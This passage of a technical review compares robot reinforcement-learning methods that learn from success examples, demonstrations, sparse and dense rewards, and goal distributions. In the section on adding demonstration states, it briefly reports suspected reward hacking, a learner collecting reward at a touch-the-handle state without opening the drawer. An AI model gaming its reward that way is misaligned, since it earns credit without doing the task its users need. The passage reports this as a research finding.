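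The experiments used five seeds per method and task, and tested the Panda policies in 50 episodes every 25,000 steps and the others in 30 episodes every 10,000. VPACE consistently learned every task except the original relocation task, with the largest gains on hard tasks such as restacking and inserting blocks. Results for the other methods varied much more between seeds, especially on the Panda tasks. The Panda results are success rates, but the Sawyer and Adroit results are only returns, so "learned" on those tasks means a high return and not a verified success.

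The exploration bonus didn't improve SQIL. The researchers speculate that the robot sought new states at the expense of the task. If so, auxiliary tasks help because they lead the robot to states that matter for the task, not just to new ones.

VPACE also penalizes value estimates that climb too high. Without this penalty, the auxiliary tasks still helped, but performance on the Panda tasks got worse as training went on. The penalty made little difference overall on the Sawyer and Adroit tasks. SQIL with the penalty but no auxiliary tasks did at least as well as plain SQIL, but it fell far behind VPACE on six of the more complicated tasks, including stacking, inserting, closing the box and bin picking. So most of the gain on hard tasks came from the auxiliary tasks, and the penalty prevented the decline on the Panda.

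The auxiliary tasks can also be added to other example-based methods. When VPACE used DAC's learned classifier instead of SQIL's fixed rewards, it eventually performed about as well but tended to take longer. With RCE it often did far worse. Eysenbach and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that RCE learns faster because it doesn't learn a separate reward, and they noted that SQIL, which doesn't learn one either, was the fastest of the competing methods on image-based tasks. In the 2024 comparison, learning a reward with DAC also slowed training, but it didn't prevent the robot from learning the tasks.

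None of these tasks tests a main attraction of success examples, which is that a set can show several different ways to finish, such as putting a book into any of several empty slots. Ablett and colleagues point out that the examples for every task form roughly a single cluster, and they don't know how VPACE would handle more than one.

### Why SQIL lost in 2021 and won in 2024

Ablett and colleagues found that SQIL did better than RCE in almost all cases. They traced the conflict with the earlier benchmark to its version of SQIL, which differed from the original in two ways.

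One difference was that RCE used the average of a one-step and a ten-step target, while SQIL used only a one-step target. A one-step target updates each state using the value estimate one step later. Suppose the robot first opens the drawer 150 steps into an episode. With one-step targets, the effect of that success moves back one state at a time, so it takes about 150 rounds of updates to reach the start. With ten-step targets, it takes about 15. The drawback is that the ten steps came from whichever policy was in control at the time, which may have been a poor one.

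The other difference was the loss function, the formula that measures how far the network's output is from its target. The original SQIL uses squared error, and its value estimates can go well above 1. According to Ablett and colleagues, the 2021 version used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which keeps the output between 0 and 1. Eysenbach and colleagues describe their SQIL as using the standard loss for value functions, so readers could not have spotted the change from the paper alone.

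Ablett and colleagues then ran the code that Eysenbach and colleagues had released, adding multi-step targets to its SQIL but keeping the cross-entropy loss. This version of SQIL and RCE performed nearly identically on average over the 2021 environments. Ablett and colleagues' own SQIL, which used squared error, did better than both on average.

| Version of SQIL | Loss | Multi-step targets | Result against RCE |
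|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021 | Cross-entropy | No | Much worse |
| Ablett and colleagues, 2021 code with one addition | Cross-entropy | Yes | Nearly identical |
| Ablett and colleagues, own code | Squared error | Yes | Better on average |

The step from the first row to the second is the most convincing part of the diagnosis because it changes only one thing in the rival group's own program. It also fits the 2021 paper, where RCE lost much of its performance on two tasks without the ten-step targets. Eysenbach and colleagues had called their SQIL an "ablation" of RCE, meaning a version with parts removed, but they removed two parts at once, so their result couldn't show which one mattered.

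The gain from the second row to the third could come from the loss, from other changes Ablett and colleagues made in their own code, or from both. They changed SQIL's reward for the robot's own steps from 0 to −1, which improved its results, and added small random noise to the success examples. They also changed the Sawyer observations. The 2021 benchmark used a version of Meta-World from January 2020, which gave the learner only the positions of the gripper and the object, so it couldn't tell whether the fingers were open or how anything was moving. Ablett and colleagues added the finger reading and showed the learner three successive observations at a time.

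The 2024 study's comparison within its own code is better controlled. RCE got the same richer observations, noisy examples and multi-step targets, and it did at least as well as the original RCE program, but it still lost to SQIL in almost all cases. The 2024 study also had some uneven tuning, since SQIL benefited from its adjusted reward. The study's own method was also built on SQIL.

Ablett and colleagues don't explain why squared error should do better. It has one disadvantage, which is that it needs a separate penalty to keep an ordinary state's target from exceeding the target of a success example, while cross-entropy does this automatically. One possible reason it does better is that its values are more spread out. With cross-entropy and a discount factor of 0.99, a state ten steps from success has a target of about 0.904 and a state eleven steps away about 0.895. With the rewards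 that Ablett and colleagues used, the same two states are worth about 8.09 and 7.91. This gap is 20 times as wide, which may make the difference easier for the network to learn.

The classifier-based baselines in 2021 may also have been weaker than necessary. Eysenbach and colleagues describe multi-step targets only for RCE. Their DAC also used absorbing states, which add an artificial end state to each episode. Ablett and colleagues dropped these for every method after finding that they caused major problems when episodes end only because time runs out. Nobody has rerun the 2021 versions of DAC, VICE, ORIL and PURL with these changes, so the claim that they made no progress on hammering or bin picking applies only to those implementations.

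Running more seeds would not have revealed any of these problems. Running five seeds measures the random variation in one program, but all five share the same loss and targets, so a badly configured baseline fails the same way each time. A fairer test gives each baseline every general improvement that the new method has, changes one component at a time, and checks that the baseline can match its published results on tasks where it did well. The simple reaching task from 2021 was too easy for that check.

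### Newer methods

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison of SQIL and RCE on the 2021 tasks. Ablett and colleagues tested two more example-based methods from 2021, and both did much worse than SQIL, DAC and RCE. One was EMBER, a model-based method for long tasks that learns from images. The other was RCE with an added term that lowers the value of actions missing from the robot's data. Both were tested outside the conditions they were designed for, so the same caution applies.

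*Contrastive Example-Based Control* (Hatch and colleagues, 2023) proposed LAEO, a method that learns from success examples and a fixed store of unlabelled robot data, without new trial and error. LAEO learns which states tend to follow many steps after an action, rather than learning a reward, and the researchers show that this can stand in for a Q-function. They report that it beat methods with learned rewards across a range of tasks, including reaching, pushing, opening a window and closing a drawer. These tasks overlap only partly with the 2021 set, and the training conditions differ because RCE and SQIL collected new experience throughout.

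The most recent related work, by Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), departs further from the 2021 setting. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* trains a classifier to separate the robot's successful episodes from its unsuccessful ones. It uses the classifier's output as a dense reward, on top of a reward of 1 for finishing the task. The dense reward has the same form as the one in VICE. But unlike in example-based control, the robot learns after each episode whether it succeeded, so it can keep adding its own successes to the positive examples.

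They tested this on 16 simulated kitchen tasks with three seeds, starting from a policy already trained on demonstrations. Their method learned faster and performed better at the end than a variant whose positive examples stayed fixed at the successes from the first 20 episodes. But when they trained from scratch on two other tasks with 200 demonstrations, their method only tied with GAIL, an older imitation method that keeps its positive examples fixed and gets no success signal. They suggest that when a robot starts at 0% success, both classifiers get nearly the same data. If so, a fixed set of positives may be enough early on but become a disadvantage once the robot begins to succeed.

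Another of their experiments supports this. They deliberately mixed successful episodes into the negative data on one of those two tasks, and learning slowed as the share of successes rose. SQIL and VICE have a similar problem by design, because they label the robot's own successes as failures.

Tsao and colleagues also write that their method outperforms success classifiers such as VICE and MURAL, but they list neither as a baseline. They don't use any of the 2021 tasks either. Anyone using those tasks would need the January 2020 version of Meta-World, with the modified scores and the scripts that made the examples, because McLean and colleagues found that scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable.

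## Simulated comparisons with hand-written rewards

Several groups have trained the same robot on success examples and on a hand-written sparse reward, and learning from examples usually worked better on the harder tasks. Hardly anyone has compared an example-based method with a good dense reward.

### When the correct reward stays at zero

On some tasks, random movement almost never earns a sparse reward. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024), a policy that picked actions uniformly at random ran for 75 million environment steps, or 600,000 episodes, in each simulated Sawyer task and never reached a success state. The real Panda arm that learned to open a drawer took four minutes per 1,000 steps, so it would need nearly seven months of continuous running to take 75 million steps.

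A policy doesn't stay uniformly random during training, but a run of zero rewards doesn't push it in any particular direction. Earlier methods had solved these tasks with dense rewards or a series of intermediate goals. The learner in the 2024 study had only a single goal state, so it is related to the goal-image methods.

### The 2018 VICE experiments

When Fu and colleagues introduced VICE, they also trained a learner on the true sparse reward, which was 1 for every step inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. A third learner used a frozen success classifier, whose failure examples were states from a random policy.

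The simulated comparisons used three tasks. In Maze, a point had to get through a small maze using 64 by 64 pixel images taken from above. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a spot three metres away using its joint angles and coordinates. In Pusher, an arm with seven joints had to push a cylinder to a target using camera images and joint readings. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five seeds, with the spread in brackets.

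| Task | Success examples | Environment steps | Frozen classifier | VICE | True sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 750,000 | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant | 500 | 10 million | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 10 million | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

These figures come from the ALL version of VICE, in which the goal is success at every step. The three learners ranked in the same order on every task with the ANY version, in which the goal is to succeed at least once.

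The sparse true reward did better than VICE in the maze, probably because a point wandering around a small maze soon finds the goal, and the reward is then exactly right. It did worse on the two tasks where success is harder to reach by accident. The Pusher result is firmer, since the gap of 0.08 is much larger than the spread. On Ant, the spread for the sparse reward is almost as large as its average, which suggests that some seeds reached the goal while others hardly moved. Under ANY, the two learners' results overlap heavily, at 0.62 (0.55) for VICE and 1.01 (1.55) for the sparse reward. Five seeds are enough to show that the sparse reward was unreliable on Ant, but not how much better VICE was.

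The frozen classifier came last on all three tasks. Under ANY, its Ant policies finished an average of 3.93 metres from the goal, further than they had started.

Part of the gap between VICE and the true reward may come from measuring performance by distance to the goal. A robot that stops just inside the goal region collects the full sparse reward at every step, so a learner trained on that reward had no reason to move closer. Fu and colleagues included the sparse reward only as a guide to how hard the tasks were, and noted that it had an advantage over VICE because the learner could observe whether the event had happened. On Pusher, VICE had the advantage of 10,000 success examples.

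### Ten pictures and occasional questions

Singh and colleagues cut the number of examples to ten per task in 2019. They simulated a Sawyer arm that saw nothing except a colour picture of 48 by 48 pixels, and gave it three tasks:

- push a mug to within 3 centimetres of its place on a coaster
- hook a cabinet door by its handle and open it by 45 degrees
- pick up a tennis ball and hold it within 3 centimetres of a point 20 centimetres above the table

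Ten pictures are too few for VICE to learn to recognize success reliably, so Singh and colleagues extended it to VICE-RAQ, in which a person labels some states during training. At fixed intervals, the person judges whether the state that the classifier has scored highest since the last query is a success. If it is, the state joins the success examples. Otherwise nothing changes, because VICE already treats every state the robot visits as a failure. Singh and colleagues also tried querying the states that the classifier was least sure of, which is the usual choice in such systems. This worked less well because the most damaging errors are failures that the classifier confidently labels as successes.

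The comparison tested VICE-RAQ against VICE without questions, RAQ (which asks questions but doesn't use the robot's other states as failures), a frozen classifier, and the true sparse reward, with five seeds each. On pushing, VICE and VICE-RAQ solved the task with every seed, while the other three succeeded in only some runs. On door opening, VICE-RAQ reached a success rate of nearly 100% across seeds, while VICE and RAQ each succeeded in only some runs. The sparse reward and the frozen classifier failed with all seeds but one, even though the door began up to 15 degrees open in half the episodes, which should have helped the sparse reward. On picking, VICE-RAQ was again far ahead, and the sparse reward failed with most seeds.

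Besides success examples, VICE-RAQ learns from answers to its questions, each of which gives the true sparse reward for one state. On the door task, though, it asked only once every 10,000 steps and still beat the sparse-reward learner, which got the correct answer at every step. VICE, which asks no questions, is the cleaner test of success examples alone. It clearly beat the sparse reward on pushing, but its lead on the door task was less secure.

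Singh and colleagues tuned the methods somewhat unevenly. They kept the underlying learning algorithm's default settings for every method but tuned the classifier's training for each method and task, then made fresh runs for the final results. The sparse-reward learner had no classifier, so it got no equivalent tuning.

### The same auxiliary tasks, with a true reward

In 2024, Ablett and colleagues tested whether auxiliary tasks, which bring the robot closer to success, could help it learn from sparse rewards. They used SAC-X, the older method from which VPACE takes its scheduler. The robot practised the same auxiliary tasks as under VPACE, but learned from the simulator's true sparse rewards instead of success examples.

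VPACE learned two of the hardest Panda tasks, restacking blocks (Unstack-Stack) and fitting a block into a tight slot (Insert), with 200 examples per task. SAC-X never completed either one.

This result comes from only two of the study's 19 simulated tasks, and the paper's abstract calls the comparison preliminary. On an easier task, such as lifting a block, the true reward might have done as well as the examples or better. The two learners also penalized value estimates above different limits. The learner with success examples used their average value as its limit. SAC-X has no such examples, so Ablett and colleagues used the highest theoretically possible return. A looser limit allows more overestimation, but a tighter one seems unlikely to have led SAC-X to a first success.

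The source of the examples matters more. For the Panda tasks, Ablett and colleagues took them from the final states of expert policy runs recorded for an earlier project. Each example shows a state that a policy had reached, with the blocks in exactly the right place. The sparse-reward learner had no access to those states. A more informative baseline would have put the same 200 states into the sparse-reward learner's replay buffer with a reward of 1 and used the true reward for everything the robot did. The study has no such baseline, so readers can't separate the value of having the examples from the value of doing without the reward.

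### How a learned signal can beat the reward it approximates

In VICE-RAQ and VPACE, an approximation of success works better than success itself, which seems odd. The two methods achieve this by using the success examples in different places.

VICE-RAQ uses the success examples only to train the classifier, whose output is the reward for a Q-function trained on the robot's own steps. If a drawer counts as open at 15 centimetres, the sparse reward is 0 at both 2 and 10 centimetres. A classifier might put the chance of success at 0.02 at 2 centimetres and 0.3 at 10, so the reward, which is the log of that probability, rises from about −3.9 to −1.2. This gives a robot that has never opened the drawer to 15 centimetres a reason to prefer the longer pull.

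Training the classifier on blended pictures, which smooths its output, greatly helped on door opening and picking, the two tasks where the sparse reward failed with most seeds. It slightly hurt on pushing, where the sparse reward sometimes worked. These results are some evidence that a classifier with a sharp boundary is little better than a sparse reward. However, blending also makes it harder for a network to memorise ten pictures, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

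VPACE's rewards are two fixed numbers, so it gives no partial credit. Its advantage comes from including the success examples in the Q-function's training data. Each update uses 128 of the robot's own steps and 128 success examples, so the Q-function learns from the start that a finished stack is valuable. It also assigns more value to states that resemble a finished stack, even though the robot has never built one.

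Under a sparse reward, the main task's reward is zero until the first success, and even that success has little effect at first. If it comes after 300,000 steps, a random batch of 128 steps will include it about once every 2,300 updates, while VPACE trains on 128 success examples in every update.

The fixed numbers may also help the robot explore. With VPACE's reward of −1 for the robot's own steps, states that the robot keeps visiting without success lose value, while unfamiliar states keep the network's initial values. The policy would then tend to drift towards actions it hasn't tried. Ablett and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and it would need a separate test.

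VPACE tended to learn more slowly when a learned classifier gave partial credit in addition to the reward from the stored examples, so the examples probably contributed most to learning in these tasks. Ablett and colleagues warn that a learned reward can be misleading, especially when the classifier is trained only on end states.

All three comparisons used a fairly plain sparse reward. Tsao and colleagues list several methods that build a richer reward from the success signal alone. Some add the estimated probability of future success to the reward. One learns a dense reward that ranks whole episodes in the same order as their true outcomes, and another uses reinforcement learning to design the reward. None of these was a baseline against VICE, VICE-RAQ or VPACE, so the examples have beaten the basic sparse reward but have not been tested against these richer ones. However, a method that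 learns from the difference between successful and failed episodes needs some successes first, and on a task like those in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, it could take a very long time to reach one.

### Few tests against dense rewards

Fu and colleagues ran the most direct test of success examples against a dense reward, also in 2018 and only on Pusher. Their hand-written reward was

r = −0.2 · |block − arm| − |block − goal|

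where each pair of bars stands for the distance between two things. If the arm is 0.3 from the block and the block is 0.5 from the goal, the reward is −0.56. Touching the block raises it to −0.50, and pushing the block halfway to the goal raises it to −0.25.

VICE performed about as well as this reward, averaged over five seeds. That is a good result for a method that learned from pictures, since the reward needs the block's exact position, which a real robot usually doesn't have. But VICE had 10,000 success examples, and the reward had two terms and one weight, so the result is weak evidence of how examples would compare with rewards as carefully tuned as Meta-World's newer ones.

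Later studies mostly left out the comparison with hand-written rewards. Singh and colleagues included no dense reward in their simulated experiments, and the one they used in their real-robot cloth-draping test did not depend on the cloth.

*DrS* (2024), which learns dense rewards for tasks with several stages, tested VICE-RAQ alongside human-written dense rewards and a "semi-sparse" reward, which equals k while the robot is in stage k. With a drawer, that might mean 1 for gripping the handle and 2 for opening it. But because the experiments involved no people, VICE-RAQ could check the simulator's true success condition without limit. This gave it the full sparse reward, so its results don't show how well it would do with a few dozen pictures supplied by a person.

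| Study | Method that learns from success examples | Sparse-reward baseline | Dense-reward baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, 2018 | VICE | All three tasks | Pusher only |
| Singh and colleagues, 2019, simulation | VICE-RAQ | All three tasks | None |
| Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021 | RCE | None | None |
| Ablett and colleagues, 2024 | VPACE | Two of 19 tasks | None |
| *DrS*, 2024 | VICE-RAQ with unlimited answers | Semi-sparse only | Human-written |

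The two studies that included a dense reward treated it as an upper limit on performance. Fu and colleagues call theirs an oracle, and *DrS* describes the human-written rewards as an "upper bound" because they contain so much knowledge of the task. Newer results from Meta-World suggest that hand-written rewards can perform less well than these labels imply.

### Meta-World in 2026

In *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three rewards on 16 Meta-World tasks: the benchmark's newer dense reward, the success signal alone, and the success signal plus guidance from generated video. The robot learned from camera images with DrQ-v2, a more recent algorithm than the one Singh and colleagues used.

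To produce the guidance, they adapted a large video-generating model to each task with three to five recordings of an expert. At the start of every episode, the model generates a new video of the task that begins from the robot's current view. A separate network then measures how closely each camera image matches the frames of the video, and the reward has two parts:

- The first rewards progress towards a target frame. With its weight of 100, a rise in similarity from 0.80 to 0.82 earns 2. Once the similarity passes a threshold, usually 0.85, the target moves four frames on.
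- The second rewards a near-exact match with any later frame, usually at a similarity above 0.98. The amount is the frame's position in the video, so frame 200 earns 200. Frames that the robot has already matched or passed earn nothing.

Training on the success signal alone did not reliably produce stable learning across the 16 tasks. This fits the results from 2018 and 2019 and shows that better algorithms for learning from images have not removed the problem. Adding the video guidance raised performance to the level of the expert dense reward on most tasks and above it on several, including assembly, hammering and opening a drawer. Liu and colleagues present these results as learning curves without a table of final scores, so the size of the gap can only be estimated roughly.

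The drawer task shows how a dense reward can go wrong. The expert reward includes a term for the distance between the gripper and the handle. The quickest way to reduce that distance is to move straight forward until the gripper presses against the outside of the handle, where it can't pull. To hook the handle, the gripper would have to rise, move over the top and come down on the inner side, but the first part of that route takes it further from the handle and lowers its reward. A policy that explores by small random changes tends to get stuck at this position, a local optimum. The generated video shows the gripper going over the handle, and the robot learned to follow it.

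Some of the dense reward's losses may reflect the conditions of the test. Its designers made sure that it worked with PPO, a different learning algorithm, and gave the robot up to 20 million steps. Liu and colleagues allowed only 500,000 steps in their tests without a success signal. They name three tasks as wins over the dense reward, but two of them used special settings. On assembly, the success signal had ten times its usual weight, and hammering had its own similarity thresholds. The drawer task used the standard settings, so it is the most convincing of the three.

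A video shows the whole route, so video guidance doesn't test success examples. Such examples might not have avoided the trap at the handle. In the drawer examples that Eysenbach and colleagues made, the gripper always touches the handle, so a classifier might partly reward touching it from the wrong side. But the drawer is also open in every example, which should keep the score low while the drawer is closed. Nobody appears to have tested this.

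The existing results can't settle the question either, because the simulated drawer tests from 2021 and 2024 used numerical positions and reported no success rates, whereas Liu and colleagues used camera images and the newer rewards.

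## Simulated comparisons with full demonstrations and goal images

The generated videos in the 2026 Meta-World study helped because they showed the robot a route to the goal. A full demonstration also shows a route, and its last frames are success examples. But in two simulated studies, from 2021 and 2024, the extra information in full demonstrations made the results worse than with success examples alone.

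### Demonstration states in place of success examples

Alongside their seven-task benchmark, Eysenbach and colleagues trained RCE on states picked at random from expert demonstrations instead of success examples. RCE did worse, and they conclude that it doesn't work on full demonstrations.

That follows from RCE's design, which treats every supplied state as a finished task. Suppose a demonstration lasts 150 steps and the drawer is open for the last 30. Four in five of the random states then show the drawer closed or still moving, and RCE trains its classifier to score them as successes.

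SQIL also did worse with demonstration states, which is more surprising because Reddy and colleagues designed it for demonstrations. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that SQIL may be solving a version of example-based control, but the evidence for this is thin. They used the weak version of SQIL that Ablett and colleagues later corrected, and they describe the data as states, whereas the original SQIL also uses the recorded actions. They plot the result but give no figures for the size of the drop.

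### Demonstration states added to success examples

In 2024, Ablett and colleagues ran a milder test that kept the 200 success examples for each task and added 200 states from expert runs. One version added only the states, and another added the expert's actions as well. Both kept the auxiliary tasks and the value penalty, so only the data changed. At the robot's rate of five actions per second, 200 states are about 40 seconds of movement.

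Both versions peaked lower than VPACE did with success examples alone. This result also comes from learning curves without final scores.

They suspect reward hacking, in which a learner collects reward without doing the task. SQIL gives every supplied state the same positive reward. If the demonstrations pass through a state where the gripper touches the handle of a closed drawer, that state earns the same reward as an open drawer. It is also easier to reach, so the robot may settle there. They report no separate test of this hypothesis, such as a count of where the weaker policies stopped.

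### How a robot can get stuck halfway

The same group had encountered the problem a year earlier in *Learning from Guided Play* (Ablett, Chan and Kelly, 2023), which introduced LfGP, the method that VPACE builds on. LfGP already had the scheduler and the auxiliary tasks, but it learned each task from full demonstrations. For every task, it trained a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the robot's and used the classifier's output as the reward.

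To explain why plain imitation fails, they built a six-state problem that represents stacking a blue block on a green one. The robot starts in state 1. In states 2, 3 and 4, it has reached, grasped and lifted the blue block, respectively. In state 5 the gripper is above the green block, and in state 6 the robot has dropped the blue block and must start again. An episode lasts five moves. The robot can go through states 2, 3 and 4 to state 5 and stay there for its last move, or it can jump straight from state 1 to state 5 without the block.

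The true reward, which the robot never receives, is 1 for each move that stays in state 5 and −5 for the jump. Instead, the robot gets one demonstration of the proper route, and a perfect classifier gives it a reward of 1 for each move that appears in the demonstration and −1 for any other.

| Route | True return | Reward for matching the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, grasp, lift, move over, stay | 1 | 5 |
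| Jump to the green block, stay four times | −1 | 3 |

The proper route still scores highest under the matching reward, so equal rewards for intermediate steps can't be the whole explanation. The rest is what the robot happens to try. In the worked example, it takes the shortcut in its first episode. In the next two, it reaches for the blue block, drops it and collects penalties. Its value estimate is then 0.49 for the shortcut and 0.13 for reaching towards the block, so it takes the shortcut whenever it picks the move with the higher estimate.

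This small problem doesn't favour success examples over demonstrations, because state 5 is the same whether or not the robot has stacked the block. If a person supplied only state 5 as a success example, the shortcut would earn 4 and the proper route 1, because the shortcut gets there sooner. Success examples help with real stacking because they show where the blue block is, so a robot hovering over the green block when the blue block isn't there doesn't match them.

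Ablett and colleagues saw the same behaviour in the full simulation. They trained DAC, the classifier-based method from the earlier benchmarks, on stacking demonstrations without auxiliary tasks. It learned to hover near the green block but never learned to grasp the blue one. LfGP was reaching and pushing the blue block after 200,000 environment steps, and by 600,000 it could grasp the block, move it and nearly stack it.

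### What Learning from Guided Play compared

The 2023 experiments used four tasks for the simulated Panda arm: stacking, restacking, bringing a block to a zone, and inserting it into the tight slot. LfGP received 1,000 recorded steps for each main and auxiliary task, a total of 6,000 for each of the first three main tasks and 7,000 for insertion. Methods that learned only the main task received the same total, all from that task.

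One such method was behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's action in each state. It needs no environment steps. Success examples can't be used this way because each is a single state, with no action to copy.

LfGP and DAC trained for 2 million environment steps, or 4 million for insertion, with five seeds. LfGP matched the expert on stacking, restacking and insertion, where all the other methods did significantly worse. On the bringing task, LfGP fell slightly short of the expert, and single-task cloning did as well as LfGP. DAC did very poorly on all four tasks. In these 2023 results, matching demonstrations by trial and error worked worse than simply copying the same data, unless the method also practised auxiliary tasks.

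They also added 200 final states per task to the demonstrations, each paired with an action of all zeros. They drew 95% of the expert data for training the classifiers from these states, which are very close to success examples. The extra states improved performance, and they think this is because the reward then favoured finishing the task. LfGP still performed much better than the other methods when they replaced the final states with 200 ordinary steps from the demonstrations. They ran these variations only on stacking.

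Adding end states to demonstrations therefore helped in 2023, and adding demonstration states to end states hurt in 2024. Both results fit the idea that end states are the most useful part of the data for a learner that tries to imitate it. But the two projects' scores aren't comparable, because for VPACE Ablett and colleagues slowed the robot from 20 actions per second to 5, changed what it observes, and dropped one auxiliary task.

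The demonstrations in *Learning from Guided Play* (LfGP) came from expert policies that the researchers had first trained on dense rewards. They describe many of those rewards as particularly complex and needing a lot of manual shaping. The stacking reward had five parts, covering the distance to the spot above the green block, lifting, closing the gripper near the block, opening it after stacking, and backing away. Even so, training stalled on the harder tasks until the researchers started it from a policy that could already move the block. LfGP generally learned the main tasks in fewer environment steps than its experts needed. This is a rare comparison of demonstrations with dense rewards, but it is loose because the experts also used a different scheduler and had a head start from another task.

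### Why the 2024 test may understate demonstrations

VPACE had already learned both tasks in the 2024 test from success examples and auxiliary tasks, so adding demonstrations could more easily lower its peak performance than raise it.

The expert runs also came from the researchers' own high-performing policies. A policy trained with VPACE can only demonstrate routes that VPACE can find unaided, while a person might demonstrate others. The best test would have been the original Adroit relocation task, on which every method failed. Ablett and colleagues took their success examples from human demonstrations of that task but didn't test the full recordings.

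In another respect, trained policies give better demonstrations than people, because they don't hesitate and they move at the speed and with the actions that the learner will use. If these clean recordings lowered the peak, ordinary human ones might lower it further under the same learning rule.

That rule is the main reason for caution. RCE, SQIL and LfGP all put the demonstration states into one pool and reward the robot for being in similar states. This discards the order of the states, which a demonstration has and a set of end states lacks. A learner that keeps the order can give later states more reward than earlier ones.

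### Demonstrations as value estimates

Basiri Azad and Boedecker (2025), in *Fill in the Blanks*, kept the order in a simple way. Their method, SODA, learns from a sparse reward and a few successful demonstrations. If a demonstration reaches the goal at step T, the state at step t gets the starting value

V(s) = γ^(T − t)

which is the return that the demonstrator went on to earn from there. With γ = 0.99 and a demonstration of 100 steps, the first state is worth 0.37, the state halfway through 0.61, and the last one 1. A robot sitting at the halfway point can see something better ahead, so it has no reason to stop.

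The method depends on a high discount factor. With γ = 0.95 the first state is worth only about 0.006, which an untrained network's random output can drown out. (Basiri Azad and Boedecker print 0.00002, which is closer to the value for γ = 0.9.)

They first tested the idea on FrozenLake, a grid maze with holes and a reward only at the goal. The learner stored its values in a table and started from one demonstration. They measured how often it chose a suboptimal action in the states it visited, before any trial-and-error learning.

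| Maze | With one demonstration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Hard | 0.38 | 0.74 |

The policies acted at random 20% of the time, so with four possible actions even a perfect table would score 0.15. When every state in the medium maze counts equally, the figure with a demonstration is only 0.58. Most of the gain therefore comes from the robot staying near the demonstrated path, where it has learned which actions to take.

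Next they used neural networks on two standard control problems, landing a craft (LunarLander) and making a two-legged body run (HalfCheetah). TD3, a common learning algorithm, did well with a dense reward but solved neither problem with a sparse one. SODA solved both with the sparse reward and ten expert demonstrations. It also succeeded with demonstrations from a half-trained expert, and with only one expert demonstration, though more slowly. They ran three seeds.

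A more common way to use demonstrations is to store them in the replay buffer and fill half of each training batch with them. This helped only a little on these two problems. Basiri Azad and Boedecker attribute this to the sparse reward, because almost every step of a demonstration has a reward of 0. In a batch with 128 steps from 100-step demonstrations, only about one step has a nonzero reward. All 128 success examples in a VPACE batch do, which may be why success examples in the replay data help so much and whole demonstrations help less.

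Other researchers have had better results from storing demonstrations in the replay buffer. Ablett and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made learning from rewards much more efficient, and they suggest that success examples may have a similar effect. In 2017, Rajeswaran and colleagues also made learning much more efficient on the Adroit hand, with a method that begins by copying the demonstrations. Researchers use demonstrations in much the same ways on real robots.

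These results do not prove that demonstrations beat success examples, because Basiri Azad and Boedecker included no example-based method. SODA also had the true sparse reward, and its experts had trained on dense rewards. Neither problem involves handling objects, and Basiri Azad and Boedecker call the environments relatively simple.

| Study | How the learner used the demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|
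| Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021 | Random states in place of success examples | RCE and SQIL both did worse |
| Ablett and colleagues, 2023 | 1,000 steps per task, with auxiliary tasks | Matched the expert on three of four tasks |
| Ablett and colleagues, 2024 | 200 states added to 200 success examples | Lower peak than examples alone |
| Basiri Azad and Boedecker, 2025 | Starting values for a learner with a sparse reward | Solved two problems that the sparse reward alone did not |

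No simulated study appears to have matched the human effort behind the two kinds of data. *Learning from Guided Play* matched the number of recorded steps. Its 6,000 steps are five minutes of robot movement, but a person would need longer to record them because of resets and failed attempts, and could spend that time arranging finished scenes instead. A useful test would give one person a fixed time to record demonstrations and another the same time to collect success examples, then give each set to a learner that suits it. Until then, the 2021 and 2024 results support the narrower claim that intermediate states are a poor addition to success examples when the learning rule rewards all supplied states alike.

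### What one goal state can't express

Unlike full demonstrations, goal images supply less information than a set of success examples. Most methods that learn from goals train a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an extra input and is trained to reach it. Example-based control with one example is the same problem, so a larger set should help when a task can end in several ways.

*DisCo RL* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that packs items into a box. Success depends on where the items are relative to the box, and no single image can express that. Researchers often avoid this problem by specifying only the object's position and ignoring everything else, but somebody then has to choose what to ignore, which is hard when the robot sees images.

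Their alternative is to fit a probability distribution to the success examples and reward the robot for reaching states that are likely under it. In the simplest version the distribution is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean μ and a covariance Σ that records how the parts of the state vary together:

r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Suppose a robot has to place a cup 5 centimetres to the right of a box. In the success examples the box is at 20 centimetres on average, give or take 10, and the gap between box and cup is 5 centimetres, give or take 1. If b is the position of the box and g is the gap, the reward becomes

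r = −½ [((b − 20)/10)² + ((g − 5)/1)²]

By contrast, a goal state might have the box at 20 and the cup at 25, and a simple goal-reaching reward penalises the squared distance from that state.

| Final state | Task completed? | Squared distance from the goal state | Reward under the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box at 30, cup at 35 | Yes | 200 | −0.5 |
| Box at 20, cup at 30 | No | 25 | −12.5 |

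Measured by distance to the goal state, the failure is eight times closer than the success. The fitted distribution correctly ranks the success above the failure, because the examples show that the box can be almost anywhere but the gap can't vary much.

A goal state is a special case of this scheme, in which the distribution has all its probability on one point. Nasiriany and colleagues show that a distribution can also represent any reward that depends only on the state, if the probability of each state is proportional to e raised to its reward. In practice the user has to choose a type of distribution. A single Gaussian has one peak, so if a shelf has free slots at 0 and 40 centimetres, a Gaussian fitted to both puts the highest reward at 20, where there may be no slot. Nasiriany and colleagues also tried a mixture of four Gaussians, which can have four peaks, and a neural network that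 compresses the state before the fitting.

The same approach can divide a long task into parts. A robot that arranges a table might first put the red object in its place, wherever the other objects are. Given pairs of states, one with this part done and one with the table finished, the method learns which states complete the part for any desired final arrangement. It needs examples for every part, much as VPACE does for its auxiliary tasks.

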